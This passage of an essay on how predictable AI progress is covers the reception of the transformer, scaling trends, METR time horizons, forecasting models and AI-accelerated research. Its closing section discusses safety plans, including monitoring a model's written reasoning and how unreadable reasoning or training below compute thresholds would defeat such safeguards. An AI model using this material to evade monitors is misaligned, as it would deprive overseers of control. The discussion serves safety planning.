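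The same thing could be happening now. Hooker cites capsule networks, a design for computer vision that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for mainstream neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it repeatedly. Chip designers optimise for the transformer, so text diffusion might look worse than it is.

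*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can also influence hardware, and recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available. This is sensible, but the failed neural chips of the 1990s show how hard it is to influence hardware without customers. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop. To predict in 1990 when neural networks would succeed, a forecaster would have needed to predict the market for video games, which drove the development of the GPUs later used to train them.

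### Word vectors and the transformer

Two more recent ideas went through peer review at conferences, so we know something about what experts thought of them at the time. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced word2vec, which gives each word a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. It could learn good lists from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. Current language models also begin by turning words, or parts of words, into lists of numbers.

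Reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference, gave the original word2vec paper "strong reject" ratings, and it appeared there only as a workshop poster, according to CSPaper's *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*. A follow-up paper won a Test of Time award from NeurIPS in 2023, though CSPaper credits the award to the original. NeurIPS had accepted the follow-up in 2013, and one of the reviews it published calls it "a good paper", so the field recognised word2vec within a year of the rejection.

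People tell a similar story about dropout, a technique from 2012 that switches off random neurons during training so that a network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. This story is harder to confirm, because the conference that supposedly rejected the dropout paper did not publish reviews of the papers it turned down.

The transformer had an easier start. Early translation networks read a sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed set of numbers, which lost a lot of detail in long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio let the network use the whole original sentence by weighting each of its words by relevance before writing each new word, a method called attention. In *Attention is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the word-by-word reading and built a network, the transformer, around attention. It can process all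 the words of a training text at once, which suits graphics chips well.

Vaswani and colleagues reported better translations and much shorter training times. In the reviews published by NIPS (2017), now NeurIPS, one reviewer described the paper as "already the talk of the community". The reviewer expected it to have a significant impact on language processing almost instantly, but thought none of the underlying techniques was strikingly novel in itself. Another reviewer called the design "entirely novel".

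The three reviewers of the transformer paper recognised an important idea immediately, unlike most experts in the history of neural networks. Their task was easier because the chips, training data and standard translation tests already existed, so the transformer's value didn't depend on later developments. They also had to judge it only as a way to translate and parse sentences. None of them mentioned that it might become the basis of a general-purpose assistant, though nobody had asked them to look that far ahead.

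### Predicting words and checking answers

To get good at predicting the next word, a language model has to learn grammar, facts and some reasoning. For example, it can't reliably complete "17 times 6 is" without some way of multiplying.

Researchers used word prediction long before anyone saw it as a way to build a general system. From the 1970s, engineers used next-word probabilities to help speech recognisers choose between sentences that sound alike. In 2003 Bengio and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word, using about 14 million words of news text. They wanted a better language model for uses such as speech recognition and translation. GPT-3 later learned from about 300 billion words and parts of words, some 20,000 times as much.

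OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 could summarise and translate a little without being trained for those tasks, and GPT-3 did both much better. Many researchers still doubted that training models to predict text could lead much further, and the wider public noticed only when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2003, researchers had lacked the transformer, the text on the web and the money for large experiments. Few people had a reason to spend that money until experiments with smaller models showed that more compute kept improving them.

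In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and strengthens those that earn a reward. Turing proposed teaching machines through rewards and punishments, and in the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that got better at draughts with practice. Minsky and Papert mentioned Samuel's program as a case where simple learning worked because the features it used suited the game. Lighthill reported in 1973 that experts did not consider learning programs applicable to computer chess at the time. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules alone and beat one of the strongest conventional programs.

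Developers now apply the same method to language models, using problems with answers that a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass tests. McCarthy and colleagues described such problems in 1955, calling a problem well defined if a machine could test whether a proposed answer was valid. The only way of solving them that they mentioned was to try every possible answer in order, which they said was inefficient.

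Lighthill's combinatorial explosion explains what they lacked. A system that guesses among ten options at each of twenty steps succeeds once in $10^{20}$ tries, so it practically never earns a reward to learn from. Suppose instead that a model has learned enough from human text to choose a good step 80% of the time. It gets all twenty right with probability

$$0.8^{20}\approx 0.012,$$

or about once in 87 tries, and further training can strengthen whatever it did on those occasions. Next-word prediction was therefore a complement of this kind of training. OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 convinced most of the field that the combination worked.

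### Methods that pull ahead at scale

A researcher with the right chips can still test a good method and find it disappointing, because some methods outperform others only with a lot of compute. Suppose that after training with compute $C$, in some convenient unit, one method has an error of $10C^{-0.05}$ and another $14C^{-0.07}$. The second method has the higher error until $C$ reaches about 20 million, and the lower error beyond that.

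| Compute $C$ | Error of first method | Error of second method |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| $10^5$ | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| $10^7$ | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| $10^{10}$ | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The curves cross when $C^{0.02}=1.4$, which means $C=1.4^{50}$, or about 20 million. The second method needs 17 times as much compute to match the first method's error at $C=10^3$, but only about a sixth as much to match it at $C=10^{10}$. A laboratory limited to 1,000 units of compute would therefore have good reason to reject the method that works better at large scale.

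The laboratory could test both methods at several small sizes and extend the curves, but a small error would change the result greatly. If the 14 were really a 15, the crossing point would move from 20 million to about 640 million.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in real methods by comparing the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1997 design that reads text one word at a time and was a leading choice before 2017. They trained small versions of both at a range of sizes, then worked out how much less compute a modern transformer needed to reach the same error as the LSTM.

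The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target, which took the transformer about $10^{15}$ operations, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to 2017 training budgets raises the ratio to about 77. For 2023 budgets of around $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a ratio of 352, even for a transformer with older settings.

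Most of the other improvements tested were small and did not grow with scale. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM on small budgets, but the measured figure was 7.9.

The other large gain that depended on scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to use most of it on a bigger model and relatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. The two approaches do about equally well at the scales Kaplan tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Kaplan's team had recognised the importance of scale but still got the details wrong, which later researchers traced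 partly to the small size of the team's experiments.

On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together account for 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. An earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), attributed only about a fifth of the gains over nine years to the transformer, but warned that this estimate might be too low.

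The larger figure warrants caution. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 6,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the factor of 352 depends on extending a curve far beyond the data. There is also little published work on how best to scale up an LSTM, and better settings might have narrowed its gap with the transformer. Even the reconstructed total, a 3,360-fold gain, is well below the earlier estimate of 22,000.

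The transformer also outperformed the LSTM at every scale in these experiments. Its early users could see that it was better, but not how much better it would become. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that other methods may hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. If so, researchers have probably tried some of them at small scale and given up.

### Old concepts and new scale

There is a good case that today's AI needed no new concepts, and that what people missed was how well old ideas would work with vastly more compute. Backpropagation was still the field's central algorithm in 2013, more than forty years after Linnainmaa's thesis. Next-word prediction dates from 1948, learning from rewards is about as old, and a reviewer in 2017 thought the transformer combined familiar techniques.

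The figures from Gundlach and colleagues even suggest how long scale alone might have taken to make up for a missing idea. The compute that developers spend on notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. At that rate, a 352-fold handicap takes

$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 4.1}\approx 4.2\text{ years}$$

to overcome. Had nobody invented the transformer, LSTMs might have reached the same performance four or more years later. This assumes that investors would have kept paying for slower progress. It also counts only arithmetic, and an LSTM makes poor use of a graphics chip because it has to process words in order.

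Many of the ideas behind today's AI were either little known early on or not yet invented. Before 1974, hardly anyone knew about both backpropagation and neural networks. Attention did not exist until 2014, so a researcher in 1990 with more computers would still have had to invent it or something that did the same job. People who list the old ideas behind today's AI also choose them knowing which ones worked. In 1990, logic programming, expert systems and many other competing ideas were at least as respectable.

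Fiction writers also foresaw some parts of AI and missed others. Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, compared well-known stories with how AI developed and found none from before 2017 that clearly describes the transformer's attention mechanism. Several writers did come close to describing what AI would do. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), a computer learns which jokes are funny from two people's ratings. In Richard Powers's *Galatea 2.2* (1995), a neural network learns language, badly at first. Yu scored the stories himself, knowing how AI had developed, so the resemblances may look closer than they are.

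The roboticist Hans Moravec came nearest to foreseeing the importance of scale. In 1976 he argued that AI had far too little computing power, the opposite of what the Dartmouth proposers had thought. In 1998 he estimated that a computer would need to carry out about a billion instructions a second to match the human retina. He estimated that the brain is about 100,000 times larger, so matching it would take $10^{14}$ instructions a second. He extended the trend in computer prices and predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. Graphics cards for gamers came close to it in 2022.

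Moravec recognised the importance of computing power and predicted its trend more than twenty years ahead. The figure of $10^{14}$ for the brain is much less certain. He did not predict that the machines would learn mainly by guessing the next word, but his hardware forecast didn't depend on that.

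## What can be forecast about AI progress if its methods cannot?

Moravec could forecast the price of computing power more than twenty years ahead without knowing how engineers would build the chips. Forecasts like this can work because a price reflects the combined effect of many separate improvements.

Suppose a hundred teams are working on a machine, and each has a 10% chance every year of finding a way to make it 2% cheaper. In an average year ten succeed, and the cost falls by about 18%. In most years between seven and thirteen succeed, so the cost falls by between 13% and 23%. A forecaster can predict this range without knowing which teams will succeed or what they will find.

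If all the progress instead came from one team, with a 10% chance each year of making the machine 87% cheaper, the long-run rate would be about the same, but there would be a 35% chance of a decade without any improvement. AI algorithms may be closer to this case, since Gundlach and colleagues credited the transformer with most of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct. Growth in compute is more likely to be steady because it comes from a combination of chip design, manufacturing, construction and investment.

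### Costs as random walks

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such trends can be trusted. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of a technology's cost in year $t$. In their model,

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t,$$

where $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $s$. Shocks don't wear off, so a bad year leaves the cost higher in every later year. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

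To forecast $T$ years ahead, average the last $m$ yearly changes and assume that the cost will keep changing at that rate. The variance of the error is then

$$s^2\left(T+\frac{T^2}{m}\right).$$

The $T$ term comes from the accumulated shocks of the next $T$ years, and the $T^2/m$ term comes from getting the rate wrong. An average of $m$ noisy changes has a variance of $s^2/m$, and the forecaster repeats the same error every year for $T$ years. With ten past changes, the typical error is about $1.05s$ at one year and $7.7s$ at twenty. Farmer and Lafond also multiply the variance by $(m-1)/(m-3)$ because forecasters have to estimate $s$ too, which raises the errors to about $1.2s$ and $8.8s$. The two terms are equal when $T=m$, so when forecasters look further ahead than their data goes back, getting the rate wrong contributes more to the variance than future shocks do.

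Solar panels have been getting about 10% cheaper a year, with $s$ around 0.15. From ten years of data, a forecaster would expect the price in twenty years to be about 14% of today's, but anything from 4% to 43% would be within one typical error. The price will very probably fall a lot, but the forecast of how much is too imprecise to base a contract on.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, using only the data available at past dates to forecast later costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. The errors grew roughly as the formula predicted once Farmer and Lafond allowed for the fact that good and bad years tend to come in runs. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. The forecasts needed no information about why any cost had fallen. By comparison, experts' forecasts of the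 cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

The test was easier than real forecasting in one way, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies that had not clearly improved over their whole recorded history, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. Someone forecasting early in those histories would not have known to leave them out. The results also suggest caution about AI, because the technologies that improved fastest were the noisiest. DNA sequencing improved fastest in the data, and its $s$ was 0.83, more than five times that of solar panels.

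### How long a task can AI finish?

AI has no single price to track, so forecasters have looked for other quantities. They argue most about the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI model on each task several times and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to how long the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than the model's speed, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes two-hour tasks much faster than a person would.

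*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching about an hour by 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold every year. The table extends both trends from 27 hours.

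| November | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 2027 | 270 hours | 89 hours |
| 2028 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |
| 2029 | 28,000 hours | 950 hours |

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. By 2029, the faster trend reaches tasks that would take one person fourteen years, and the slower one tasks that would take about half a year. The fast trend is only a few years old, so by the rule above, most of the uncertainty in any forecast more than a few years ahead comes from not knowing the rate.

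Some forecasts over shorter periods can already be checked. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably fall between 15 and 40. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, so she might have done better to keep it, though the comparison is loose because the tasks had changed by then.

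A forecast based on a particular cause did worse. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonable arguments that progress might be very fast that year, perhaps reaching an eight-hour horizon by August, because developers were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. Developers did scale it up, but no big jump followed. The horizon's doubling time was about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 before that. Trend extrapolation looks better in both cases, though two forecasts of less than a year are limited evidence.

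### Ways the trend could break

The most obvious way the trend could end is for its inputs to stop growing. Developers have achieved longer horizons partly by spending more on compute every year, and investors could decide not to fund further increases. Forecasters can at least watch for this, since budgets and chip orders appear before the models do.

The measure could also fail. METR warned that its earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and Cotra noted that the 95% range for the 12-hour model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to test because somebody has to pay people to do them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in those times would change the horizons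 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the longest tasks to its best people, but this remains untested.

Multiplying the length of a task by ten may not always increase its difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as their length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have come from this easier range. The recent acceleration can't be explained this way, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

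A more serious doubt is whether the trend describes work that people care about. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found recent acceleration mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check and which therefore suit reinforcement learning. METR has begun to test judgement as well. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

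*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. It used horizons for 80% success, which are shorter than those for 50%. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. The central estimates for real work were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, so the benchmark figure was 133 times the first and 177 times the second.

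The gap is probably real but smaller than this. Some tasks in any company are impossible as stated, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them are, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are, it can never reach 80%. Impossible tasks affect the 50% level less. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. This suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours in real research, roughly a ninth of the benchmark figure. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a constant ninefold gap would delay the forecast milestones by less than a year. But Naam thinks the gap is growing, and if he is right, the benchmark trend could continue for years while the forecasts based on it fail.

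### Counting insights and multiplying steps

Some forecasters prefer to start from what remains to be discovered. The Median Group, a small research organisation, built a model from a dated list of past insights in AI. If researchers have found a share $f$ of the insights they need in $t$ years, and they keep finding them at the same rate, the remaining time is

$$t\,\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

At the average pace of the past eighty years, finding the remaining insights would take 80 more years if the fraction already found, $f$, is half, 20 if it is four-fifths, and about 4 if it is 95%. The dates of past insights can't be used to estimate $f$, because nobody can list the insights that are missing.

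*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. It lists ten necessary steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded. The steps include inventing the algorithms (60%), finding a way for AI to learn faster than people do (40%), getting the running cost below $25 an hour (16%), building cheap robots (60%), and avoiding delays from war (70%) and regulation (70%). Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

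As they admit, a method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". This doesn't make the answer wrong, because a goal that really needs ten uncertain things is unlikely. The trouble comes from steps that people could complete in ways the forecaster hasn't thought of. Suppose a goal has five steps, and for each the forecaster knows one method with a 60% chance of working. The goal then has a probability of $0.6^5$, or about 8%. If each step also has two unconceived alternatives, each with an independent 30% chance, the chance of completing a step rises to

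$$1-0.4\times0.7\times0.7\approx0.80,$$

and the chance of completing all five rises to about 34%. The forecaster was right about every method she knew and still too low by a factor of four.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this objection and replied that their steps were generic enough to cover any method. This is fair for "we invent algorithms", which is a prediction by function, but less convincing for the running cost, where the 16% depends on how much compute an AI would need. Their best guide to that was the brain, which they estimated performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second. Another common estimate is $10^{15}$, at least 100,000 times lower. They allowed for errors of several powers of ten, but still centred their range on the brain.

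Incomplete lists can also make a forecast too high. A forecaster who lists ten requirements and misses an eleventh implicitly gives it a 100% probability of being met. She can't tell which way to correct her forecast unless she knows whether she has missed more routes or more requirements.

### Prices for methods nobody has invented

Cotra tried to avoid listing methods. In a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she estimated how much compute it would take, using 2020 methods, to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took her reference points from biology. A human brain does perhaps $10^{24}$ operations between birth and adulthood, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history may have done about $10^{41}$. She based other estimates on the size of the human genome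 and on how much data a neural network as capable as the brain might need.

Cotra weighted each estimate, then projected how quickly algorithms would become more efficient, chips cheaper and budgets larger. This gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by roughly 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. The method can produce very different dates because the lowest and highest biological estimates differ by 17 powers of ten. If the effective compute that a project can afford grows tenfold every two years, projects would reach the highest estimate 34 years after the lowest.

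Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and future AI systems will use resources in such different ways that a figure for one is almost useless for estimating the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive in the year when computers can draw 20 watts. He also expected the decisive methods to be unlike those of 2020, and nobody can work out how much computation a method will need before inventing it. Cotra's allowance for better algorithms treated such inventions as a smooth reduction in the computation that existing methods need. Yudkowsky's example was Moravec, who expected in 1988 that computers would match the brain's power by about 2010. The fastest computers reached the speed he named, but human-level AI didn't come with them.

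Karnofsky, who had commissioned Cotra's work, replied that he used it to set rough bounds rather than to pick a date. If the methods of 2020 would be enough with a certain amount of compute, then AI should arrive by the time people can afford that much, and an unforeseen method could only make it arrive sooner. This is a good answer if those methods would be enough, but Cotra assumed that they would and did not show it. The report is also much less attractive if it gives only rough bounds, because a funder wants to know whether AI will come in ten years or forty.

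Since then, developers have got further with transformers, text and compute than many of Cotra's critics expected, which supports her decision to take the methods of 2020 seriously. But developers have also added training on checkable answers, and the success of that combination surprised most of the field, so the dispute is not yet settled.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks AI can already do a little, but a bad guide to tasks it can't do at all. He cites economists and others who assumed that future AI would just be a better version of present AI. In 2013 Frey and Osborne tied automation to what programmers could specify in rules, shortly before neural networks made this largely unnecessary. Around 2018 another group described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to write and draw.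 In 2016 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, published a table of what AI could do that, by Erdil's account, left out question answering, programming and mathematics.

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil reasons from the brain, using four conditions that together would be enough to match it:

- about $10^{15}$ operations a second to run the system;
- about $10^{24}$ operations to train it;
- as much training data as a person encounters in a lifetime;
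- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which should fit in less than 100 megabytes, since it had to fit in the genome.

Developers can already meet the first three for most tasks, so only the algorithm is missing. Evolution found one using at most $10^{45}$ operations of search, a limit Erdil takes from physics. He estimates that people have used between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ operations so far, and expects this total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the search is equally likely to succeed at each remaining power of ten, that growth covers three of about fifteen powers, which gives a 20% chance of success by then. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

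Yudkowsky's objection applies here too. The brain proves that a good algorithm exists, but there is no evidence that researchers' chances are spread evenly over the powers of ten, or that training neural networks counts as searching for such an algorithm the way evolution did. The 20% comes almost entirely from that assumption.

Erdil's argument about difficulty is more useful than his number. He reasons that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving but very little time to make people good at science, so scientific reasoning should be easier for AI to match than its reputation suggests. AI's successes in mathematics in 2026 fit this argument, which he made in March 2025. But mathematical proofs are also easy to check, and that could explain the successes instead. Research that is hard to check would be a better test, and METR's results on judgement fit his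 argument less well.

### What AI researchers expected

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when AI will reach various milestones. In 2016, the 352 who answered gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. In 2022 the date was about 2060. A year later, after ChatGPT came out, 2,778 researchers gave a date of 2047. The earlier forecasts can't have been very reliable if the date moved thirteen years in one year.

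The answers also depend on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for automating every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than the date for automating every task. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the gap is hard to defend.

The milestones are easier to check. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam, a notoriously hard American mathematics competition for undergraduates. In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

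It took three years. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). A strict reading of the forecast might require an AI system to solve such a problem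 alone, but even by that standard 2050 looks too late.

We notice these striking errors because the milestones have arrived, and the same selection made models look too pessimistic in CUSP. Milestones with short expected times are a fairer test, and some of those forecasts were too optimistic. In 2016, the researchers gave AI an even chance of beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds within about three years, but people were still winning after that.

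The surveys asked about functions, so respondents could answer without conceiving of a new method. But being able to describe a milestone doesn't help much in predicting when it will be reached. Researchers in 2023 understood what solving a Millennium problem meant, but to predict when AI would solve one, they had to guess how well language models would combine with reinforcement learning and automatic proof checking. The first convincing results of that combination were still a year away.

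### When AI does the research

All these forecasts measure time in calendar years, on the assumption that people will keep doing research at roughly the usual speed. That assumption is now in doubt. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that in September the company reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

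METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. It also reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning.

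Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling is a bigger change than it sounds. Better algorithms are only part of progress, and compute supplies the rest. If algorithms normally supply a share $a$ and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to speed up by a factor $x$, where

$$(1-a)+ax=2,\quad\text{so}\quad x=1+\frac1a.$$

This gives 3 if $a$ is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour, because the rate grows with the square root of labour. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find, and arrives at AI making researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported about twelve times.

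The conclusion is sensitive to the overall speed-up assumed at the start. If that speed-up is 1.4, the same steps give an $x$ of 1.8 and just over three times the labour, before allowing for harder ideas. Self-reports are weak evidence because people are not good at judging how long a task would have taken without help.

If faster research produces better AI, which makes research faster still, decades of ideas could arrive within a few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report to mean that there is no clear obstacle to this. But OpenAI warns that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress will probably grow more slowly than measures such as how much code its researchers write. Chips take years to design, large training runs take months, and a model that can't design a useful evaluation may also be poor at choosing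 what to investigate.

Faster research would also shorten how far ahead anyone can foresee methods. In the invented field described earlier, a tenth of the methods give way each year to ones that rely on concepts nobody has today. If research became several times faster, each calendar year would bring several years' worth of replacements.

| Speed of research | Methods that today's forecaster could still describe after three years |
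|---|---|
| As before | 73% |
| Twice as fast | 53% |
| Five times as fast | 21% |
| Ten times as fast | 4% |

If AI research moves ten times faster, forecasters will know as little about the methods in use three years ahead as they used to know about those thirty years ahead.

However, faster progress doesn't have to bring faster conceptual change. Much of the progress since 2012 came from using old ideas with more compute, and automated researchers may spend most of their time on tuning and testing. They would then improve existing methods more quickly without replacing them. But AI systems could also speed up conceptual change, because they can try combinations of ideas that no person has had time for and don't depend on a supervisor in the same field to decide which ideas are respectable.

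AI could help with foresight too. A forecaster could ask an automated researcher to test hundreds of half-formed ideas at small scale and report which ones improve with compute. But people would still have to recognise which results mattered, and they may fall behind. Alpöge published his 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a conventional paper to explain it. Mathematicians knew within a day that the hypothesis was true, but they will probably take much longer to find out which ideas in the proof are useful elsewhere.

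### Safety plans built on today's methods

Many plans for keeping AI safe depend on how current systems work. For example, developers can watch for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If a later design reasoned in numbers that nobody can read, developers would lose this safeguard. Tools for finding concepts inside a transformer might not work on whatever replaces it. A law that applies above a certain amount of training compute would not cover a dangerous model that a better algorithm allowed developers to train below that threshold.

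Planners can't prepare for each unknown design, but they can base some of their rules on what AI systems do, whatever their design. For example, a company could promise not to deploy a model whose behaviour its monitors can't follow. Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger of this kind. Cotra describes its threshold as the point when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Applying the rule requires measuring the acceleration but not knowing which methods will produce it. Cotra, who has not seen the redacted evidence, thinks the threshold has already been crossed, while Anthropic has said only that it may be reached imminently.

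Rules about functions still depend on technical work. A promise to monitor a model does little good if nobody knows how to monitor it, and researchers can develop monitoring only for systems that exist. A good argument for concentrating on those systems is that, if AI is about to take over much of the research, the first models to do so will probably be similar to today's. Their developers will need to trust them before handing over the work of making later models safe. On this view, today's safety methods need to work only until that handover.

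The plan therefore depends on noticing when the methods stop working. A company that reviews its safeguards every two years is assuming, knowingly or not, that research moves at a certain speed. If research goes five times as fast, two years' worth of change happens in under five months.
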